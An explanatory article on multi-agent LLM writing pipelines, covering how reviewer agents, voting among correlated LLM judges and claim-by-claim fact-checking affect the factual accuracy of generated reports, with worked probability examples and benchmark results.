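# How well multi-agent writing systems work, and whether a reviewer agent catches their factual errors

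## What a multi-agent content pipeline is and what counts as quality

A multi-agent content pipeline is a chain of language-model agents that turns a request into a finished document. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as web search, and lets it take several steps on its own. In a pipeline, the agents divide the work. For example, one searches for sources, another writes a draft, and a third checks the draft and sends it back. Companies and research groups have built such pipelines for literature reviews, scientific papers, software documentation and general research questions.

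The writer is the agent that produces or revises the text. A reviewer is an agent inside the pipeline that examines a draft and reports errors or rejects it. Developers add reviewers because language models can state false things fluently, and a second agent might notice the writer's mistakes. Experiments can test how often reviewers catch these mistakes and whether the finished document is better as a result, but the answers depend a good deal on what counts as better.

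### From request to finished text

LiRA (Literature Review Agents) is a convenient example because it has both a reviewer and an editor. Go, Ly and colleagues (2025) built it to write literature reviews, which summarise the published research on a topic. In its basic form, it starts from a topic and a collection of papers.

An outline drafter receives the topic and the abstracts of up to 50 of the papers. It writes several candidate outlines and merges them into one, with roughly eight sections of about four subsections each. The outline also describes what each section should contain and suggests papers to support it.

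Subsection writers then work in parallel. Each receives a description and papers that a similarity search matched to that description, normally no more than a quarter of the collection, and returns about 1,000 words. The writers cite papers by full title because, with bare numbers, they could easily use one that belongs to the wrong paper or to no paper. A later step converts the titles into numbered references. The article's title, abstract and conclusion come last.

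Writers working in parallel tend to repeat one another and clash in style, so an editor receives the whole draft and revises its transitions, vocabulary and flow. Go and colleagues limit the editor to presentation, so it is not supposed to change any factual content. A false statement in the draft should therefore remain after editing, with better wording.

The reviewer judges intermediate products, such as the outline or a section. Its criteria, which the developers adapted from guidelines for systematic reviews, include completeness, transparency, clarity and contribution. If a piece falls short, the reviewer returns structured feedback and the pipeline generates the piece again. After three rounds the pipeline moves on regardless, so a section can reach the final article without ever satisfying the reviewer. Go and colleagues give factual accuracy as a reason for having a reviewer, but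 none of these four criteria requires checking individual statements against their sources.

### Ways to arrange the agents

The simplest arrangement is a single agent that plans, searches and writes in one loop. It may also reread and revise its own draft. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, still count this as one agent because every step runs in the same loop with access to the same history. This arrangement is the natural baseline for more elaborate systems.

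In a sequence, each agent works on the previous agent's output. *Story2Proposal* (2026) describes a sequence for writing scientific manuscripts. An architect plans the sections and records which items each must contain, a writer drafts each section, a refiner makes the drafts consistent with one another, and a renderer produces the typeset file and validates its structure. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, adds that a developer can put an ordinary program between two steps as a gate, for instance to check that an outline meets certain criteria before drafting begins.

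An orchestrator with workers is more flexible, because the orchestrator chooses the subtasks after seeing the request. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial system of this kind. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, giving each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on its task. The subagents search separately and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines them, orders more research if it sees gaps, and passes the report to a citation agent, which decides where the citations belong. In the centralized teams that *Agents that Matter* (2026) describes, workers see only their own conversation and the orchestrator's messages, so only the orchestrator can notice if two workers return contradictory figures.

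Independent agents do not communicate with each other, and a final step merges their outputs. Kim and colleagues used an aggregator that joined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so that any benefit would have to come from parallel work and not from error correction. Other versions do take a vote, which is straightforward when a question has one short answer but much less so when the output is a ten-page report.

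The last pattern is the writer-reviewer loop, which Anthropic calls evaluator-optimizer. One agent writes a draft, another criticises it, and they repeat the cycle until the draft passes or they reach the round limit. The loop suits tasks with clear criteria. Anthropic's longer guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, gives the example of software documentation, where the reviewer can compare the text with the code it describes. Reviewers of other prose often have nothing outside the draft to check it against.

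Real systems mix these patterns. In *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for research in applied mathematics, a coordinator sends chapters to parallel writers, runs a review for missing content, and addresses every item raised before asking several reviewers about the quality of the writing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) includes a paper-writing prompt that calls for five independent reviewers, an assessment of their findings, and corrections by another agent. The assessment step can remove mistaken criticism before the correcting agent acts on it. Agents can also communicate directly, as in the debate arrangement in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), where three agents read all earlier answers and then take a majority vote. The best arrangement depends on the task.

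### The parts of quality

Evaluators usually judge a document claim by claim, where a claim is one statement that somebody could check as true or false. They do this because, as *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) explains, a polished answer can mix well-supported claims with unsupported ones, and a single verdict on the whole answer cannot separate them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, distinguishes two questions about each claim, whether it is true and whether the cited evidence supports it.

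An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose someone asks whether a town should renew its bicycle-hire scheme, and a pipeline returns this paragraph:

> The scheme opened in 2019 with 400 bicycles, according to the council's launch notice. Revenue grew by 15% in 2024, according to the operator's annual review. By the end of that year the scheme had 1,200 bicycles, according to the county transport survey. The fleet had therefore doubled in five years.

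The launch notice gives 400, which is correct. The annual review reports 15% growth in users but doesn't mention revenue. Revenue also grew by 15%, as the company's accounts would show, but the paragraph doesn't cite the accounts, so the revenue claim is true but unsupported by its source. This claim is modelled on an example in *Nomad* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system. The transport survey supports the fleet size of 1,200, but that figure is a misprint for 1,020, so the claim is false. The closing sentence is false and also inconsistent with the paragraph's own figures, because going from 400 to 1,200 is tripling. A careful reader could catch that inconsistency without opening any of the sources.

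Two of the four claims are true and two have support, so the scores for truth and support are identical, but only the claim about the launch is both true and supported.

Published evaluations do not use these words uniformly. *Autonomous Research Agents* uses "factuality" to mean truth, while *Nomad* uses it to mean support. *Nomad*'s judge model receives only the claim and the text of the cited source, and returns 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Anthropic also explains "factual accuracy" as a match between claims and sources. Interpreting a factuality score therefore requires knowing what the grader was given, because a grader that saw only the cited page can only have measured support.

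The usual measure of support is citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that their cited sources support. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* traces it, along with its companion, citation precision, to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. In the version that Go and colleagues use, a language model $m$ looks at each claim $c_i$ together with its cited sources $Ref_i$ and returns 1 if they support the claim and 0 if not. Over a set $C$ of claims, recall is

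$$R_c = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|} m(c_i, Ref_i).$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their claims. A citation counts if the claim's sources together support the claim and either this source would be enough by itself or the support would fail without it. Adding irrelevant references to a well-supported sentence therefore lowers precision but doesn't change recall. Go and colleagues also multiply recall by $1 - e^{-0.01n}$, where $n$ is the average number of claims per article, to penalise short articles. At 100 claims per article this factor is about 0.63, so a system with flawless citations would have a recall of about 0.63. Figures for "citation recall" from different papers do not always measure the same quantity.

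Many checkers examine only sentences with citations, so they would skip the sentence about the doubled fleet, which has none. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, traces an uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on and checks it against the sources those sentences cite. The doubling claim would be checked against the launch notice and the transport survey, and it would fail.

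None of this measures completeness. The request was about renewing the scheme, but the paragraph never mentions its cost to the town. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) measures coverage with a rubric, a weighted list of points that a good answer to the particular question should contain. The coverage score is the weighted average across those points. If the rubric here gave weight 3 to the cost to the town, 2 to the number of users and 1 to the size of the fleet, and we checked only whether each point appears, the paragraph would score one sixth because it gives only the fleet size. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that claim-by-claim scores don't detect such gaps. A system can even raise its truth score by avoiding the assertions that are hardest to get right.

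The text of a report doesn't show what it cost to produce, since one agent or a dozen might have written the same paragraph. Kim and colleagues express cost as overhead, the extra work a multi-agent system does as a percentage of what a single agent needs. For example, if a pipeline uses 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and a single agent uses 50,000, the pipeline's overhead is 300%. If that pipeline also writes the better report, the improvement might come from the arrangement of the agents or just from the larger budget. A cost-matched comparison rules out the larger budget as an explanation by giving every system the same limit on money or tokens.

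### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer reports 15 claims as errors.

| | Reviewer reports it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Many papers call this recall, but it is a different measure from citation recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the reviewer reports as wrong, 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real errors, 6 out of 15, or 40%.

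Most of the reviewer's complaints here are mistaken, even with a false-alarm rate of only 10%, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. A reviewer can also reach a detection rate of 100% by objecting to every sentence, so the detection rate means little without either the false-alarm rate or the share of complaints that are correct.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which 10 claims are wrong. The reviewer can't supply that knowledge because it is the one being tested, so it has to come from a grader outside the pipeline that scores the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three kinds of grader: ordinary code, which is cheap but brittle; language models, which are flexible but need calibration against people; and people, who are slow and expensive.

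Reviewers and graders can check for much the same problems, but only the reviewers' findings can change the text. In *Are Multi-Agents the new Pipeline Architecture for Data-to-Text Systems?*, Osuji, Timoney and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that turns database entries into sentences, with checking agents after each of its three stages. Some of those agents test whether the text is faithful to the data. After the run, three of the researchers and several language models rated the finished texts for additions and omissions, among other things. A grader may also have material that the pipeline never sees. The model that scored LiRA's articles for coverage, structure and relevance could refer to the human-written review of the same topic. But graders are not always fully independent of the pipeline. Go and colleagues judged LiRA's citations with gpt-4o-mini, the same model that had written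 the articles.

An experimenter can test a reviewer alone by giving it a fixed set of drafts and computing its detection rate, without running the rest of the pipeline. In the full pipeline, the writer then has to act on the reviewer's reports. It may correct a reported error (a repair), replace it with a new one (a miscorrection), or act on a false alarm and spoil a correct sentence (damage). The final text can therefore be no better than the draft even when the detection rate is good. Grading only the finished text does not show which stage was responsible for the score. One remedy is to remove or replace a single agent and run everything again, as Go and colleagues did when they ran LiRA without its editor and, separately, with a different model as reviewer.

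### Kinds of evidence

Probability models take a reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates as given and are used to calculate when adding the reviewer should help. Scoring finished reports claim by claim shows how often their claims are wrong or badly sourced, and comparing reports with a list of required points shows what they leave out. Experimenters can measure how many errors a reviewer finds by planting known mistakes in a text and counting the ones it reports. They can also use naturally occurring errors, which are more realistic, but someone must first identify them.

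Testing whether review improves the final text requires an experiment that compares documents produced with and without it. Varying what the reviewer has to work with, or when it runs, helps explain the result. Cost-matched comparisons can show whether one way of organising the agents beats another on the same budget. Finding where in the chain an error began requires traces, the full records of what each agent received, did and passed on during a run.

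## What probability theory says about adding a reviewer

A reviewer's reports can lead to both repairs and damage. A short calculation gives the expected balance between the two.

### One reviewer, one round

Suppose a draft contains $N$ claims, of which $E$ are wrong. If the reviewer's detection rate is $d$ and the writer repairs a reported error with probability $r$, the repair rate, review removes $E \cdot d \cdot r$ errors on average. If the false-alarm rate is $f$ and each false alarm leads to damage with probability $h$, review adds $(N-E) \cdot f \cdot h$ errors. The expected number of errors after one review is then

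$$E' = E - E\,d\,r + (N-E)\,f\,h.$$

A miscorrection needs no term of its own, because the claim was wrong before the revision and is still wrong afterwards.

The following numbers are invented. Two writers each produce a draft of 200 claims, with 10 errors in the weaker writer's draft and one in the stronger writer's. Both drafts go through the same review, with $d = 0.6$, $r = 0.5$, $f = 0.02$ and $h = 0.2$. The fractions are averages over many such drafts.

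| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 10 | 1 |
| Real errors reported | 6 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 3.8 | 3.98 |
| Precision | 61% | 13% |
| Errors repaired | 3 | 0.3 |
| Correct claims damaged | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Errors after review | 7.76 | 1.50 |

In both columns, the reviewer finds 60% of the errors and wrongly reports 2% of the correct claims as errors. But the stronger writer leaves it almost no errors to find and just as many correct claims to misreport, so most of its reports are false alarms and the expected number of errors rises by half.

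### The break-even point

Review lowers the expected number of errors only if

$$E\,d\,r > (N-E)\,f\,h.$$

Equivalently, review helps when precision is above $h/(r+h)$, because each real error among the reports leads to $r$ repairs on average and each false alarm leads to $h$ cases of damage. Here the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Precision is 61% on the weaker writer's draft and 13% on the stronger writer's, so review helps only the weaker writer's draft.

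The 29% threshold is the same for both writers, but it is much harder to reach when errors are rare. In a draft with 10 errors, the reviewer could wrongly flag up to 7.9% of the correct claims before review did net harm, compared with about 0.75% in a draft with one error. So a better writer needs a reviewer that raises far fewer false alarms for the same number of errors found. It would also help if the writer checked each report before changing anything. If that reduced $h$ from 0.2 to 0.05, the stronger draft would end up with 0.9 errors instead of 1.5.

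Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for any model call that revises an existing answer. Reitich combines finding and fixing into one correction rate $c$ (here $d \cdot r$), and false alarms and damage into one corruption rate $\gamma$ (here $f \cdot h$). If $p_0$ is the share of answers that are right at the start, the extra call helps only when

$$c > \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\gamma.$$

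The multiplier in front of $\gamma$ is 3 when 75% of the answers are right and 19 when 95% are. For a draft with one error in 200 claims, it is 199.

The effect of revision depends on how many answers are right to begin with. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had models reconsider their own answers without new evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, answering arithmetic word problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because they had started with 17% and 89% of their answers right. The tasks differ as well as the models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that revision can lower accuracy even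 when a model changes few of its right answers to wrong ones.

The total number of right answers before and after review shows only the difference between how many errors were fixed and how many right answers were made wrong. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic problems right at first and 183 after correcting itself. It must have made at least 8 right answers wrong, and could have made as many as 17 wrong if it also fixed all 9 original errors. Those two cases would need quite different remedies, and distinguishing them requires a record of each answer before and after review.

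More rounds of review bring a draft closer to the break-even point but not past it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models the right answers after each round as those that stayed right plus those that became right. With the invented rates above, the weaker writer's 10 errors fall to 7.8, then 6.2, then 5.1 after three rounds, the maximum in LiRA. With further rounds, they level off at about 2.6, where the reviewer introduces as many errors as it fixes. The stronger writer's draft climbs from 1 error towards the same 2.6. These figures assume that the rates stay the same from round to round. The paper found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but a reviewer that has missed an error once may well miss it again.

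### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A second reviewer seems like a cheap way to raise the detection rate. If each of two reviewers misses 40% of the errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only $0.4 \times 0.4$, or 16%. But language models learn from similar data and may stumble over the same claims. The correlation $\phi$ between their misses is 0 if one reviewer's misses tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. When each reviewer misses a share $m$, the share that both miss is

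$$m^2 + \phi\,m(1-m).$$

With $\phi = 0.39$ this comes to $0.16 + 0.39 \times 0.24$, or about 25%. The second reviewer still helps, but about 1.6 times as many errors remain as would if the two reviewers missed errors independently.

The value 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of panels of models that act as judges. For each test item, the model was given a premise and a hypothesis and had to say in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. This is much like checking whether a source supports a claim. The main test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli took the most common human label as the right answer. The items were split equally between those with high, medium and low agreement among people.

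The nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3. Individually they were wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items. Kohli recorded for every item which judges had erred, and computed the correlation for each of the 36 pairs. The mean was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling then converts $n$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

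$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}.$$

The average of $n$ correlated votes is about as noisy as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes. For nine judges with a correlation of $\phi = 0.391$, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.18. Five judges already give 1.96, and adding more judges can never raise it above $1/\phi$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli calculates that independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Some of the 51 items are debatable, since on 22 of them fewer than half of the human annotators chose even the most common label. But ambiguity doesn't explain the overall result, because the nine judges were still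 worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. The effective number of votes stayed between about 2 and 2.5 on three other datasets, including one where judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

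*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is closer to fact-checking. It had models decide whether a product description supported, contradicted or left open a stated attribute, such as the colour of a laptop stand. It combined seven model families with three prompts each and ran the resulting 21 judge configurations on 12,726 products. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Model family did matter here. The error correlation was 0.53 between configurations that shared a model and 0.34 between those that didn't, and three families with one prompt each were more accurate than one family with three prompts.

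Unlike Kohli's panel, this one clearly beat its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. The comparison probably overstates the panel's advantage somewhat, because for 89% of the products, the researchers had accepted the reference label on the grounds that the panel's majority agreed with it. An expert who rechecked 400 of these labels overturned 3%. Still, a panel can evidently be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

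The effective number of votes in a given panel also depends on what is measured. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on tasks from the same collection that Kohli used. The 32 were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes when only right and wrong answers were counted. The same panels were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 on a measure of how varied their departures from human opinion were. Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges did not make the best panel. They could always improve both the accuracy and variety of the top five or seven by replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker ones, though accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points.

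### Voting and pooling

A pipeline with several reviewers needs a rule for which reports reach the writer. Under voting, the writer receives only the claims that most reviewers reported, while under pooling it receives every claim that at least one reported. The next table applies both rules to three independent reviewers with the invented rates used earlier.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Weaker writer: 10 errors become | Stronger writer: 1 error becomes |
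|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 2% | 7.76 | 1.50 |
| Pooling: any of three | 94% | 5.9% | 7.55 | 2.87 |
| Voting: two of three | 65% | 0.12% | 6.80 | 0.72 |

Pooling raises both detection and false alarms. If reviewers are independent, the pooled detection rate is one minus the product of their individual miss rates, and the pooled false-alarm rate grows in the same way. The extra damage cancels nearly all of the extra repairs for the weaker writer, and pooling is much worse than a single reviewer for the stronger one. Voting barely changes detection here but almost eliminates false alarms, so it makes review worthwhile for both writers. Voting would do less well with reviewers who each find under half of the errors. If each reviewer found 40% of them, a two-of-three vote would find only 35%.

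These figures for voting also worsen the most if the reviewers are not independent. Two independent reviewers with a 2% false-alarm rate would both object to the same correct claim 0.04% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, they would both object 0.8% of the time, about twenty times as often.

Screening papers for literature reviews shows the trade-off in practice, since each model votes on whether to include a paper. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, reports a combination of model panels that found every relevant paper, but only 27.5% of the papers it let through were relevant. Settling for 98% of the relevant papers raised that share to 41%. Letting more papers through makes sense for screening, because a person will read them and missing a relevant study is a serious error. But when a writer agent acts on every error a reviewer reports, each false alarm could make the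 draft worse.

Pooling reviewers' findings helps more when the reviewers notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared the paragraphs of scientific papers flagged by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models. All three flagged only 32% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged. Pooling could therefore find more errors, but we can't tell from the overlap alone how many of the extra flags were justified.

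In Kohli's data, the majority chose the right label on 720 of the 1,000 items, but at least one judge chose it on 949, so the vote discarded a correct label on 229. With only three labels to choose from, some of the outvoted judges will have been right by luck. To benefit from the others, a pipeline would need a way to recognise when the minority is correct, such as a further step that checks each report against a source. The effective number of 2.18 therefore describes how much averaging the votes can achieve, and should not be used to calculate how many errors nine reviewers would find if their reports were pooled.

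### Where the assumptions fail

The formula gives every error the same chance of detection. Real errors vary in how hard they are to catch, and this alone can make reviewers look correlated. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The overall detection rate is again 60%. Even if two reviewers work independently on each error, both will miss 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, which is about the same as with a correlation of 0.39. With a third reviewer, 17% would still go undetected, compared with 6% if all errors were equally hard.

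When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Human disagreement therefore explains little of why the nine models failed together, and what is difficult for models may differ from what is difficult for people.

Damage can also vary with difficulty. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science questions, self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones. This fits the break-even condition, since easy questions start with more right answers that can be spoiled. An average over a whole document could therefore hide that a reviewer improves the difficult passages and harms the rest.

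Independence fails most seriously when reviewers share their evidence. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculates what happens to a vote among nine agents that are each wrong 20% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is wrong in 2% of cases. Suppose instead that in one case out of ten, all nine rely on the same misleading evidence and their individual error rate rises to 90%. The majority is then wrong in about 12% of all cases, and in 24% of the cases where the agents are unanimous. Under these conditions, it is better to check unanimous verdicts before close ones. If the error rate with shared misleading evidence is 80% instead, it is better to check close votes first, so designers need some idea of this rate to decide which verdicts to check.

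Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, found shared failures of this kind in a real system. Four models read the same selected passages from the annual reports of US companies and looked for numerical limits in loan agreements. Gun then had other models read a sample of the reports in full, and estimated that the original four had all missed about one in eight of the reports that stated such a limit. Pooling their findings therefore could not have raised detection above 88%. Gun traced all 16 shared misses in the sample to rules the models had in common, such as which passages they received, and none to all four overlooking a clause they had been given.

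Gutiérrez (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, builds such a blind spot into the calculation. If a share $b$ of the errors is invisible to every reviewer of a certain kind, and $D$ is their pooled detection rate for the rest, the expected number of errors after review is

$$E' = E\,[\,b + (1-b)(1-rD)\,].$$

At least $E \cdot b$ errors remain, however many reviewers of that kind a developer adds. With 10 errors and a blind spot of one in eight, that is 1.25 errors. Reducing the number further requires new evidence or a different kind of check. Gutiérrez also assumes that repairs never introduce new errors. This removes the damage term, so in this version of the formula, review can never make a draft worse. That seems too optimistic for a writer that acts on false alarms.

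The repair rate also varies between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models. The strongest got 94% of its answers right at first but repaired only 16.7% of its own errors, the smallest share of the three. This may be because a strong model's few remaining errors are the hard ones. If writers in a pipeline behave the same way, the break-even condition gets stricter as they improve, both because there are fewer errors to find and because each is less likely to be fixed. The study also found that a model with a higher detection rate didn't necessarily repair more of its errors. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected only 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. The Claude model corrected more errors than it detected, which is impossible under the formula because it assumes that every repair starts with a report. Evidently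 a model can fix an error while redoing an answer without first pointing it out.

The chance that a revision damages correct work depends on what the revising model receives. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, once with the usual prompt and once with extra material that another model had written to help. The revisions broke 28 programs without the extra material and 100 with it.

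## Checking finished reports claim by claim

Review does more good than harm only if a draft contains enough errors for the reviewer to find. Evaluators estimate how many errors finished reports contain by checking the claims one at a time. This requires only the text, so it works for commercial systems whose inner workings are secret.

### From a paragraph to a score

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits long answers into "atomic" facts, each small enough to check by itself, and reports the share that a reference source supports. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors, including SAFE, which runs a series of web searches for each fact, and VeriScore, which skips claims that no evidence could settle.

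Suppose an invented report on a town's bicycle-hire scheme contains this passage:

> The scheme has been a triumph for the town. It opened in 2019 and was the first in the county. Members made 310,000 trips in 2024, most of them to work. The operator's contract ends in March 2027. A rival firm has offered to run the scheme for less.

The grader first splits the passage into seven claims, because the second and third sentences contain two each. It adds any context a claim needs to make sense alone, so "it opened in 2019" becomes "the town's bicycle-hire scheme opened in 2019". It then discards the "triumph" claim, which is an opinion, and looks for evidence on the other six.

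| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme opened in 2019 | The council's launch notice gives 2019 | Supported |
| It was the first in the county | A newspaper covered another town's launch in 2016 | Contradicted |
| Members made 310,000 trips in 2024 | The operator's annual review gives this figure | Supported |
| Most trips were to work | Nothing on the purpose of trips | Undecided |
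| The contract ends in March 2027 | The published contract gives this date | Supported |
| A rival has offered to run it for less | Nothing public | Undecided |

The last step is to turn the labels into a score, which depends heavily on the two undecided claims.

| Treatment of undecided claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Give them half a mark | 4 of 6, or 67% |
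| Leave them out | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Count only contradicted claims as failures | 5 of 6, or 83% |

*DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, divides the number of claims verified as correct by the total number extracted, which is the strictest of these options. *Thomson* (2026) scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0. Huang and colleagues are stricter still because they label whole sentences, and one failed part fails the sentence. Only one of the four checkable sentences here would pass, for a score of 25%. The same passage can therefore score from 25% to 83% even if all the graders agree on the evidence.

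Another option is to count documents with errors instead of counting wrong claims. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims in ChatGPT responses from its GPT-5 thinking model were wrong, and that 4.8% of the responses contained at least one major error. Those responses had only about seven correct claims each. If errors were independent, a report with 87 claims and the same 4.5% error rate would have a 98% chance of containing at least one wrong claim. Almost every long report would fail a test that allowed no wrong claims, so the share of wrong claims is more informative.

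### Nine research systems compared

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 900 reports that nine commercial research systems wrote on the same 100 tasks between August and November 2025. To create the tasks, the researchers had a language model invent 50 people with jobs in ten fields and write four research requests for each. They then removed requests that a model could answer well without searching, had seven experts with doctorates rate the remaining 155, and kept 100.

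An agent running GPT-5-mini split each report into parts and extracted checkable statements, such as those about numbers, dates, events and people. It then searched the web for evidence on each statement, whether or not the report cited a source, and labelled the statement right, wrong or unknown. Separately, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the reports on coverage, insight, clarity, how well they followed instructions, and criteria specific to each task.

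| System | Quality score (out of 10) | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 5.95 | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 25 | 76% | 7% | 16% |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.17 | 37 | 72% | 9% | 17% |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 81 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 47 | 62% | 12% | 27% |
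| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

Eight of the systems got between 59% (Perplexity) and 77% of their statements right, and Manus got 82%. The rest include both statements the grader refuted and "unknown" statements it could not settle, and for every system the unknown ones were more numerous. Leaving them out raises the range to 80% to 96% but hardly changes the order of the systems. An unknown statement may be invented, or it may be a true detail from a page the grader never found, and the two would call for different remedies.

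Quality and factual accuracy rankings were practically unrelated across the nine systems, with a rank correlation of about −0.08. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second on quality but eighth on facts, while Manus came eighth on quality but first on facts. The quality grader's instructions left factual accuracy to the other grader, so the mismatch doesn't show that it overlooked errors. Since a well-structured report with good coverage may be no more accurate than a poor one, developers need to measure both quality and accuracy.

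The share of correct statements also doesn't reflect how much a report contains. Gemini and DeepSeek have nearly the same share, but the average Gemini report had 67 correct statements and 4 wrong ones, while the average DeepSeek report had 19 and 2. These figures don't show whether DeepSeek left out anything important.

To test the fact-checking, four experts labelled 80 of the statements. The grader agreed with them on 73% when both "wrong" and "unknown" counted as negative. That is too low to separate OpenAI, DeepSeek and Gemini, whose shares of right statements are within half a percentage point of each other. Another expert re-examined 20 of the disagreements and agreed with the grader on 14. However, this expert used GPT-5.2, which comes from the same developer as the grader's model and might make some of the same mistakes.

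### Checking the people who check

Agreement with experts is a good test of a grader only if the experts are right. Huang and colleagues tested experts by having them label sentences from research reports in their own specialties. The experts were PhD students, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the field. Each wrote six research questions, and three research systems wrote reports on them. The experts then chose the three reports, one from each system, that they felt most confident checking.

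A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence, for instance swapping cause and effect or stretching a finding to cases it didn't cover. The others were narrow statements that their cited sources clearly supported. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

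The experts labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden tests correctly, or 60.8%. Rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 contained planted errors. If the experts labelled all 23 sound sentences correctly, they caught 64 of the planted errors, and if they labelled none of the sound sentences correctly, they caught 87, so their detection rate was between 53% and 73%. When the researchers later revealed the answers, the experts confirmed 99.3% of them, so they had trouble finding the errors, not agreeing on what counted as one.

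A pilot study suggests several reasons why checking a report claim by claim is difficult. One report can contain hundreds of checkable claims, and a single hard claim can take hours because the evidence is scattered across technical papers. Expertise is also very narrow. People who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning were slower and made more mistakes on a report about retrieval, even though both topics concern language models. Checkers lose concentration as a session goes on. Adding a second expert helps less than one might hope, because someone from a neighbouring specialty often defers to the first instead of checking the claim independently.

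Huang and colleagues therefore stopped treating the experts' labels as final. In their procedure, Audit-then-Score, a checking agent labels the same sentences as the experts. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence, and the label changes if the expert judges the agent's case to be stronger. The researchers then score the agent against the revised labels. A stronger agent can challenge those labels in turn, so the benchmark improves as agents do and measures them more accurately.

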